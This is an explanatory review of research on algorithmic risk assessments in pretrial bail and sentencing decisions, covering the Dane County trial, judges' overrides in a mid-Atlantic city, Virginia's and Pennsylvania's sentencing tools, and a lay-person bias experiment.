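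Following the score alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bails than the commissioners imposed, with no clear reduction in missed rearrests. The commissioners' decisions were better if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive, and the researchers found no weighting from 0.01 to 100 at which the score was clearly better.

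The paper's abstract states more bluntly that replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance". For new arrests, this is true only if one puts enough weight on avoiding needless cash bail. The evidence is stronger for missed court dates and new violent arrests, where the preprint reports that the score alone would have made significantly more prediction errors overall. The result is also specific to this score and these commissioners. In a mid-Atlantic city, researchers found that an algorithm outperformed most of the judges who overrode it.

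Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bails. This result is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and Llama 3 had none of the lawyers' arguments.

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people who outperformed the machine usually gained from working with it. In Dane County the judge seems to have outperformed the risk score, yet did no better with the printout than without it. The researchers searched for a rule that would show the printout only where it helped. The best rule they found showed it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales, and lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

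### Different decisions, same outcomes

These results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, so the researchers describe them as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, with two years of follow-up.

The printout again moved decisions towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when he did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% of these cases without the printout to 30% with it.

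In the printout group, 28% of all defendants went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. The fairness result must have disappointed the county, which had adopted risk assessment partly out of concern about racial disparities.

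Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as best guesses. The assessment may have been bad at ranking risk in Dane County, or bail itself may have prevented very little misconduct, in which case better bail decisions could not have prevented much either.

### Was the ranking too weak?

Danser and colleagues found that defendants with high scores for missing court did not miss it much more often than those with low scores. This suggests that the score predicts missed hearings poorly, but the comparison covers only people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. High scorers whom the commissioner thought dangerous were more likely to stay in jail, and those released late had fewer hearings to miss. Both would make the score seem less predictive than it is.

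Evidence from other places also points to modest accuracy. APPR's *PSA Research* reports an area under the curve of 0.61 (guessing scores 0.5) for new arrests in Pierce County, Washington. APPR says this meets the usual standard for such tools, so the standard is also modest. In South Dakota, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) found in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment* that the relationship between the score for missing court and actual missed dates differed between men and women. They advised limiting the use of that score.

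The error analysis also tests this explanation, and it does not depend on whether bail works. It measures only whether cash bail went to the people who would have been rearrested without it. If the score ranked people well, the changes in who got cash bail should have reduced errors even if bail deterred nobody, but the analysis found no reduction.

Even a reasonably good exchange of bail decisions would have been hard to detect in the error rate, though. Suppose the printout moves four defendants in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail and four the other way, and that 35% of the first group and 20% of the second would be rearrested on a signature bond. Moving the first four to cash bail adds 1.2 errors on balance, because most of them would not have been rearrested. Moving the other four to signature bonds removes 2.4. The net reduction is 1.2 errors per 100 cases, which would be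 hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of 1,891. The ranking was probably weak, but the unchanged error rate doesn't prove that it was.

### Does bail prevent much?

Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court if released on a signature bond, for example, but not if released on low cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either.

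If that is right, the trial had almost no chance of finding an effect on new arrests. At a score of 5, the printout led to cash bail for an extra 13 in every 100 defendants. If 5% of those were deterred, new arrests in that group would fall by 0.65 percentage points, and the extra signature bonds for low scorers would offset some of that reduction. The interim data, with 2,262 arrests, could not rule out a difference of 3.5 points either way in missed court dates. If the remaining months brought cases at the same rate, that margin would still have been about 2.2 points in the full trial. The trial showed only that any effect was too small for it to detect, so the summary's statement that the assessment "simply had no effect" is too strong.

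The 5% figure is uncertain because it compares what the same person would do under two different decisions, and nobody can observe both. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided such comparisons in their method because they generally require stronger assumptions. *Rethinking Pretrial Release*, from the social policy research organisation MDRC, offers some indirect support. It found that for most people awaiting trial, lighter release conditions worked at least as well as stricter ones at getting them to court and preventing new arrests. Its evidence concerned supervision and electronic monitoring, however, and money bail may work differently.

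If cash bail does little to deter rearrest, the 1.78 threshold should also be interpreted differently. If 27% of defendants are rearrested and cash bail would prevent rearrest for only 5% of defendants, then fewer than one in five missed rearrests was preventable. Someone who thinks that preventing a rearrest justifies two needless cash bails should then consider the average missed rearrest about 0.4 times as bad as a needless cash bail (a fifth of two). For that person, a needless cash bail is 2.5 times as bad as a missed rearrest, well above the 1.78 at which the commissioner starts to do better than the score. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the case for letting the score decide is weaker than it appears from the inconclusive results below 1.78.

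Deterrence is the stronger explanation for the unchanged outcomes because it would be enough by itself. Weak ranking is needed as an explanation only if the error rate really stayed the same, rather than changing by too little for the trial to detect.

### One commissioner, half the cases

The printout may also have added little to what Hanson already knew. He said that it used mostly the factors he would have considered anyway, and that with experience he became better at guessing what it would have shown in the cases that came without one. He might also remember a defendant's record from an earlier hearing, because the trial assigned cases and not people, so the same person could appear with a printout in March and without one in June. To the extent that he carried the scores over in his head, the trial compared a commissioner with the printout to a commissioner who half had it. (Ben-Michael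 and colleagues reduced this problem by using only first arrests.)

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a related objection. People prefer to decide consistently, so a judge who receives a score in only half of cases may give it less weight than one who always receives it. In one of their models, a judge follows the score only if the share of cases with a score exceeds some threshold. A judge with a threshold of 60% would ignore the score throughout a trial like Dane County's and then follow it after a full rollout. Hanson did not ignore the score, but he might have relied on it more if he had received it in every case.

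The error analysis assumes that the printout could affect a defendant's behaviour only by changing the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the county's pretrial office usually took the level of supervision from the printout when there was one, and used its own judgement when there was not. Two defendants with identical signature bonds could therefore have been supervised differently because of their case numbers.

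Defendants also often heard about the score. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an alleged assault on his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence asked for a second chance. Commissioner Asmus thought it was a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." The method relies on the assumption that hearing this doesn't change a defendant's conduct, which may be true. The simpler comparison of 28% with 27% needs neither assumption, because it captures every effect of the printout.

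The small number of decision-makers is a harder problem to fix. More cases would give a more precise estimate of how Hanson used the printout but reveal very little about other judges. In Albright's Kentucky data, judges differed widely in their responses to the same advice. Dane County was also unusually lenient already. From 2012 to 2016, 72% of people arrested there received only a signature bond, so a tool meant to reduce the use of money bail had less room to do so than in Kentucky, where judges waived money bail in about a third of cases.

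### Trials elsewhere

The county ended the comparison group more than seven months before the interim report came out. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, it planned to print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the same assessment in place of an older risk tool and changed its policies at the same time. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The study cannot isolate the effect of the score, and the policy changes may account for most of the result.

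More randomised trials would help to separate the effect of the tool from the effects of the county and the commissioner, and the Access to Justice Lab planned several. One, in Iowa, was to randomise cases for two years. Sostaric (2018) reported for Iowa Public Radio that the research there would end early, although the lab needed four years of data. Access to Justice Lab's *A2J PSA RCT Update* (2018) listed trials of the score in three places in Utah. The lab also planned a trial in Salt Lake County to test whether giving judges a defendant's interview answers improved on the score alone, which would provide direct evidence on the value of private information. By 2020 the lab had three trials running in another state that randomised people instead of hearings, so a defendant's cases would all come with the score or all come without it. In January 2024 the lab still promised Dane County a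 report on the combined results, but none seems to have appeared since.

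## Judges who overrode the bail algorithm in a mid-Atlantic city

The Dane County trial followed essentially one commissioner, but three economists studied 62 judges who set bail in an unnamed mid-Atlantic city with advice from the same algorithm. Most of these judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, though a few did better.

### Why overrides looked costly

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City bail cases to simulate what would happen if an algorithm ranked defendants by risk and the riskiest went to jail. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without changing the amount of crime. The gains extended to violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities.

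An algorithm can rank people that much better than judges do without most overrides being mistakes, because a judge who overrides a score has already seen it and may be picking out the few cases where it is wrong.

A gap between judge and algorithm does not prove that the judge predicted badly, because the judge may be lenient towards young people on purpose or may know something that the records leave out. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that allows for both possibilities.

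Suppose a judge sees defendants of the same race and age group, so that leniency towards the young can't explain any difference in treatment. The judge releases some who look risky on paper, and 40% of them miss court. The judge also jails some who look safe on paper, and outcomes under more lenient judges show that at most 20% of these would have missed court. Private information should have led the judge to release the safer people and jail the riskier ones among both the risky-looking and the safe-looking defendants. Yet no view about how bad jail is compared with a missed hearing can justify accepting a 40% risk from some defendants while refusing a risk of 20% or less from others.

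*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that at least 20% of the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013 failed the test. These judges treated safe and risky defendants too much alike. The share of judges who predict risk poorly could be higher, because a judge can predict poorly without making choices inconsistent enough to fail. But the test assumes that facts missing from the records matter to a judge only as clues about risk. A judge who is lenient with some defendants out of sympathy for their family circumstances could fail it without misjudging anyone's risk.

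### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who already had an algorithm's advice. Their data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city developed its tool and tested it on its own defendants. The tool gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining the roughly 16% of defendants who score a 6 for new arrest and releasing everyone else, in most cases with regular check-ins.

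The judges see the scores in a report that also contains information the tool does not use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and sometimes an officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a victim. They usually decide from this report before the hearing begins. The hearing takes place by video and generally lasts less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor.

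Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, similar to the 48% and 11% in Dane County. Because the tool recommends release far more often than detention, about six in ten of those who stayed in jail were people it had recommended releasing. Judges may not have intended some of these overrides, because the study counts anyone who couldn't pay bail as detained.

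### Releasing the same number, choosing different people

Comparing judges by how many of their released defendants get into trouble would be unfair to lenient judges, who take chances on riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

judge's gap = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

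Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends, and both rates cover only released defendants. The gap is positive if the judge chose worse than the algorithm and negative if the judge chose better. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, but prefers to jail more people, has a gap of zero.

Suppose a judge releases 845 of 1,000 defendants. The first row below shows an invented judge with an average gap, and the second and third use the study's estimates for the city.

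| Who chooses the 845 | Released defendants with misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 137 | 16.2% |
| The algorithm | 117 | 13.8% |
| A lottery | 124 | 14.7% |

This judge's gap is 2.4 percentage points. The selective labels problem arises again because the judge jailed some of the 845 people the algorithm would release, so nobody saw what they would have done if released.

Other judges' decisions help fill in these outcomes. The court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 13.0% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13.4%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases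 everyone gives an estimate of 13.8% for all low-scoring defendants, including those whom stricter judges jailed. Angelova and colleagues repeat this for a range of score cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm decided whom to release, at each judge's release rate.

The conclusions depend heavily on this step. Without it, researchers could only assume the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the line needs only a short extension, because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

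### Ninety per cent did worse

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery would have. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

The comparison with a lottery makes the judges look bad, but it also shows how little the tool achieved. In the example, the algorithm's choices led to only seven fewer cases of misconduct than a lottery. A more sophisticated machine-learning model, of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used, improved on the city's tool by another 0.4 points. With rates this close together, small errors in the estimates matter. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about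 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% is much more precise, with a standard error of six points.

The figures also suggest, surprisingly, that the city's judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and 132 of these (15.9%) went on to misconduct. If releasing all 1,000 would have led to 147 cases (14.7%), then only 15 of the 170 people in jail, or 9%, would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7% is uncertain enough that the true rate among jailed defendants could be 20%, which would make them riskier than those released. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate. The rate would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the number of cases would rise from 132 to 147, and residents may care more about the number of cases.

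The law in this city tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the defence that they were pursuing other goals is weaker than it would be at sentencing. They might still worry more about violence than about missed hearings, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only arrests for violent crimes. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

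About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. The best judges reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups to find out what set the better ones apart. They labeled judges "high-skill" if they had more than a one-in-ten chance of matching or beating the algorithm, which is a generous threshold. As a group, the high-skill judges still beat the algorithm by 1.5 points, while the others fell short of it by 3.5.

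The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. A court that tracked only how often judges followed the algorithm would not have noticed a difference. Experience, party, gender, race and past work as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics and could be a coincidence.

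Since both groups treated the recorded facts alike, the difference probably came from private information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone. Both groups' predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' led to more. So when judges departed from their usual response to the recorded facts, the better ones were usually responding to useful information and the weaker ones to noise.

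Part of that contrast comes from how the judges were sorted, because a judge with a lucky run of cases would land in the better group and also beat the prediction. But luck can't explain all of it, because a judge whose gap was one point higher than another's in the first half of their cases had, on average, a gap about 0.7 points higher in the second half.

Weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors in their reports, which do predict it. They also set money bail more often, although the reports didn't show what defendants could afford. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones gave more weight to race when deciding on money bail, and the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse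 and financial resources.

Better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those conditions prevent misconduct, they explain part of these judges' advantage. The study's measure cannot separate their effect from the effect of better release decisions.

The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to shocking cases than the better judges did. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provided no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate down by about 12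 points at its lowest, two shifts after the case. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

Angelova and colleagues think that a vivid recent event makes every defendant seem more dangerous. Fear of blame, Albright's proposed explanation for Kentucky, would also make a judge stricter after such an event. Under either explanation, the extra detentions fell mainly on people the tool recommended releasing, and those still released were no less likely to get into trouble.

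### Why the commissioner in Wisconsin did better than the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail without clearly preventing more arrests. This study tested something different from the one that found 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The Dane County comparison used the score's recommendations as written, including the threshold for switching from a signature bond to cash bail. In cases without a printout, the score recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the commissioners required it from 25%.

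A tool can rank people well and still perform badly if its cut-off is too strict. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would be rearrested on a signature bond, and the commissioner and the tool choose as follows.

| | Cash bails | Given to people who would be rearrested | Missed rearrests | Needless cash bails | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | 25 | 7 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 36 | 11 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
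| Tool limited to 25 cash bails | 25 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The commissioner makes fewer errors than the tool does at its own cut-off, but more than the tool would if it could choose only as many people as the commissioner did. The Wisconsin study made the first comparison and the mid-Atlantic study made the second, so their results could both hold even for the same score and the same judge.

The cut-off is probably only part of the explanation, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm would have done better than the judges by either standard. Its own cut-off would have released 84.5% of defendants, slightly more than the judges' 83%, with less misconduct. Dane County's main commissioner may have been as good as the top tenth of judges in the other city. He also heard a prosecutor and a public defender in each case, so he had more private information than judges who decided from a report.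 Running the ranking test in Dane County would help, but the method needs many judges with different release rates.

### Following the advice more often

A third study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared how often judges followed advice to release. It found that 15% of judges followed the advice less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, former occupation and area helped predict how often the judge followed the advice, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with anything they observed.

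Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate. The share of their assigned defendants who reoffended was no different, and racial disparities in detention were smaller. Similarly, in the mid-Atlantic data, defendants released by lenient judges did not get into trouble more often than those released by strict judges. In both studies, the stricter judges seem to have jailed many more people without being especially good at identifying the dangerous ones.

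Anwar and colleagues conclude that if reluctant judges followed the recommendations more often, courts could release more people with no effect on public safety. This is plausible but rests on a comparison between different judges. Judges who follow the recommendations willingly may also be better at choosing when to override them, and a reluctant judge ordered to comply might override them in different cases.

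### Whom to bind

The mid-Atlantic results would support binding every judge to the algorithm's ranking if the only aim were to reduce misconduct at the current release rate. That would prevent the average loss of 2.4 points, but it would also prevent the good overrides.

Judging by the study's averages, binding only the weaker judges to the algorithm would lower misconduct only slightly more than binding every judge. For gaps of −1.5 points for the better judges and 3.5 for the others to average 2.4, the better judges must have handled about 22% of cases. Binding only the others would then lower misconduct by about 2.7 points overall (78% of 3.5), 0.3 more than binding everyone.

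A court would also have to know who the weaker judges were. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in three and a half years. With that many cases, chance can move a judge's misconduct rate by about three points in either direction, which is more than the average gap. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to establish how any individual judge performed. Rambachan's more selective proposal is to use an algorithm where judges make systematic mistakes. The case for it is better for New York's busiest judges, who each heard at least 5,000 cases.

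The 2.4-point figure is based on each judge keeping the same release rate while the algorithm chooses whom to release, which would be an odd rule for a court. A real rule would more likely bind judges to the tool's recommendations, giving much of the power over bail to whoever sets the tool's cut-off. In Dane County, such a rule would have meant much more cash bail. In New York City, it would mean releasing most people without conditions, because Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that the city's current tool recommended this in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023.

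To improve decisions while leaving judges in charge, Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to ignore, requiring them to consider what a defendant can pay, and telling them about the characteristics of released defendants who later got into trouble. They would also add the facts that skilled judges use to the algorithm. They did not test these ideas, and their figures give some reason to doubt the training would help much. Only about one point of the weaker judges' 3.5-point shortfall came from predictable mistakes in using the facts in the report. The rest looked like inconsistency, which training about particular facts, such as telephone numbers, would not fix.

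A more limited rule would apply only to decisions to jail people whom the tool recommends releasing. These decisions account for most detentions in the mid-Atlantic city and became more common after a shocking case, and the RAND results suggest that courts could make fewer of them without more crime. A second judge could review each one within a day or two, which would be a stronger check than the brief reason that Kentucky's judges had to give.

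## Sentencing risk scores in Virginia and Pennsylvania

The law required bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city to consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that led to more misconduct was a mistake. A sentencing judge also considers how much punishment the offender deserves and whether the sentence will deter other people. The judge may therefore have a good reason to reject the recommendation even if they agree that the offender is likely to reoffend.

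*Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, describes Norval Morris's influential theory for combining these aims. What the offender deserves sets the maximum punishment, and the risk of reoffending can influence the sentence up to that maximum. If a theft deserves at most two years, a high risk could justify two years instead of probation, but it couldn't justify five.

Suppose a judge gives probation to a 19-year-old with a 30% chance of reoffending and jails a 45-year-old with a 20% chance for the same crime. This is a mistake if the judge's only goal is to prevent reoffending, but it may not be if the judge also thinks teenagers are less to blame. Researchers have an omitted payoff problem when they measure one result of a decision but the judge was also pursuing others.

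### A tick on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Its new sentencing commission built a risk score to select them and introduced it statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019).

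The score estimates the risk of a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommend jail or prison. A worksheet adds up points for criminal record, age, gender, employment, marital status and other factors. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for being locked up five or more times as an adult. If the total fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This usually meant probation, or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison.

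Judges could ignore the tick without explaining why, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the guidelines. They had to give a written reason if they gave an alternative punishment to someone without a tick. By contrast, Kentucky's bail law required judges to give a reason when they rejected lenient advice.

Virginia's judges gave alternative punishments to 44% of the people whose worksheets had a tick recommending one, and to 16% of those without a tick. In a statewide survey, half of judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges did not initiate every departure from the recommendations. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated.

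The tick still affected sentencing. Defendants just above the cut-off posed almost the same risk as those just below it, but they were six percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a difference in sentence length of 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

Some courts say a score should not decide a sentence in this way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may only consider such a score, not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also give other reasons sufficient to support the sentence. Iowa's Supreme Court also allowed judges to consider risk assessments, in *State v. Headley* (2019).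 These rulings don't bind Virginia, but its data show how hard the Wisconsin rule would be to enforce. A judge could give good reasons for each sentence while still being harsher to people who missed the cut-off by a point.

### No fewer people in jail

The reform did not reduce incarceration among the people it covered. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a warning, although it meant only that a defendant was not in the lowest-risk quarter. The commission had set that cut-off to match the state's 25% target.

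A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum sentence in the guidelines, yet after its introduction sentences for rape fell by about 24% compared with those for other crimes. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them some protection if they were lenient and the person reoffended. This supports Albright's idea that recommendations change who takes the blame.

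None of the researchers' measures shows a clear fall in reoffending, even though locking up riskier people should have reduced crime. In the published version's appendix, felony reconvictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Counting the three years from release instead gives a statistically significant rise of 1.6 points.

The score was a weak predictor of risk, with an area under the curve of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information, including race, and it reached only 0.59. They think prediction was difficult partly because the defendants were so similar, all convicted of fairly minor nonviolent felonies.

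### Lenient to the young, harsher to Black defendants

Judges were also more lenient with young defendants, even though young people reoffend more often. Defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to receive an alternative punishment than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac see this as a choice rather than a prediction error, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been about 15 points if judges had followed the score completely.

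In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the risk score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. In one of their simulations, keeping everyone the score recommended sparing out of jail and prison lowers the share of eligible defendants behind bars by 19 percentage points. Judges could have followed all of those recommendations and still been lenient to young people without one, so leniency to the young doesn't explain why they jailed so many people whom the score recommended sparing. It does help to explain why crime did not fall.

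Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge, even after the researchers accounted for their own estimate of each defendant's risk. Unrecorded details of the offence or plea bargain might explain some of the gap. The score created a separate disparity, because white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a tick than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment and marital status contributed to that difference.

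Even so, introducing the score did not measurably widen the racial gap in sentences across the state, probably because judges were already sentencing unequally. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tick, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but are reluctant to generalise from it because their method for identifying responsive judges was imprecise.

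The tick's influence was strongest in the first two years. After that, the jump in sentences at the cut-off was usually too small to distinguish from zero. The share of people with a tick who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have paid attention only while the tool was new and their training was recent, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. The effects of bail scores can fade faster. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites evidence that when such scores do reduce jail populations, the effect shrinks, sometimes within months. This evidence includes a Texas study by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers.

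### Pennsylvania's hidden score

Pennsylvania's judges largely ignored their sentencing tool from the start. The state introduced it in July 2020, a decade after the legislature ordered one. The tool gives each defendant a score from 0 to 18, but judges do not see it. Their form shows "Additional Information" if the defendant is low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is advice to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which might help the judge find an alternative to prison.

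For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the risk assessment tool, and neither could recall it affecting a decision. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the tool than most. The commission's data showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

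Most judges already followed a routine, ordering reports in every trial case, only in serious cases, or almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. Many knew little about the tool because the pandemic had disrupted the commission's training. Several asked Pruss where to find the recommendation on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge to check that the tool existed.

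The commission had also changed the tool in response to more than 100 public testimonies, most of them very negative. Many critics had warned of racial bias. The commission removed the risk score and a chart comparing the defendant with others, which left judges with a label that did not distinguish the safest defendants from the riskiest.

Following the advice to order a report could have defeated the tool's purpose, because a report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail awaiting a minor sentence. One judge refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

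Pruss argues that these organisational problems explain the judges' behaviour better than distrust of algorithms does. The interviews support this, because most judges wanted more data and even enthusiasts for other risk tools mostly ignored this one. Pruss, who has campaigned against such technology, also uses the findings to argue for abolishing risk tools. The Pennsylvania results support that argument only weakly, because they provide little evidence about tools that show judges a score.

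### Before the judge sees the score

Officials may influence a score before a judge sees it. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, including 16 public defenders, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviews concerned Virginia's bail score, which is separate from its sentencing score.

The bail score depends partly on whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted any work of at least 20 hours a week as a job, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described changing the answers about employment and drug use for defendants close to the cut-off, to see whether the recommendation would change. If it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answers.

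Officers can also override the recommendation openly by giving a written reason, though state guidelines limit this to 15% of cases. One officer advised against release for anyone charged with rape, whatever the score, to avoid being blamed for a later crime, and preferred to "let the judge override me". When a judge accepts such advice, the decision reflects the officer's concern about blame rather than the algorithm's recommendation.

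Riley's interviews can't show how common any of this is. If it is common, it would also undermine studies that compare people on either side of a cut-off, because officers would have chosen which side people fell on. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this in the sentencing data and found no sudden change in defendants' age, race or criminal record at the cut-off.

### An experiment with lay people

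Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested directly whether people use the same score differently for Black and white defendants. They recruited 554 people online and gave each of them written profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested if released, and earned more for accurate estimates. A random half also saw a risk score. The researchers measured its influence on the estimates for each defendant as

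influence = (average estimate with score − average estimate without) / (score − average estimate without)

If people estimate a 30% risk without the score and 40% after seeing a score of 50%, the influence is 10 / 20, or 0.5.

Participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone. When the score was higher than their unaided estimates, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. They were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was Black.

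These percentages shouldn't be applied to courts, because the participants were not judges, typically spent about 12 minutes on the task and did not have to decide whether to jail anyone. The direction of the bias is more plausible for courts, since Black defendants in Virginia received longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. Judges can also interpret a defendant's circumstances differently once they have a score. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment in which judges without risk information were less likely to incarcerate a poor defendant than a richer one, while judges with risk information were more likely to. But Virginia's statewide results suggest that such reactions do not always widen the overall racial gap.

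### Modest effects, but perhaps some over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite an analysis of 22 studies, which found that the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. They call this small, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the stronger studies of Virginia and Dane County support a smaller estimate.

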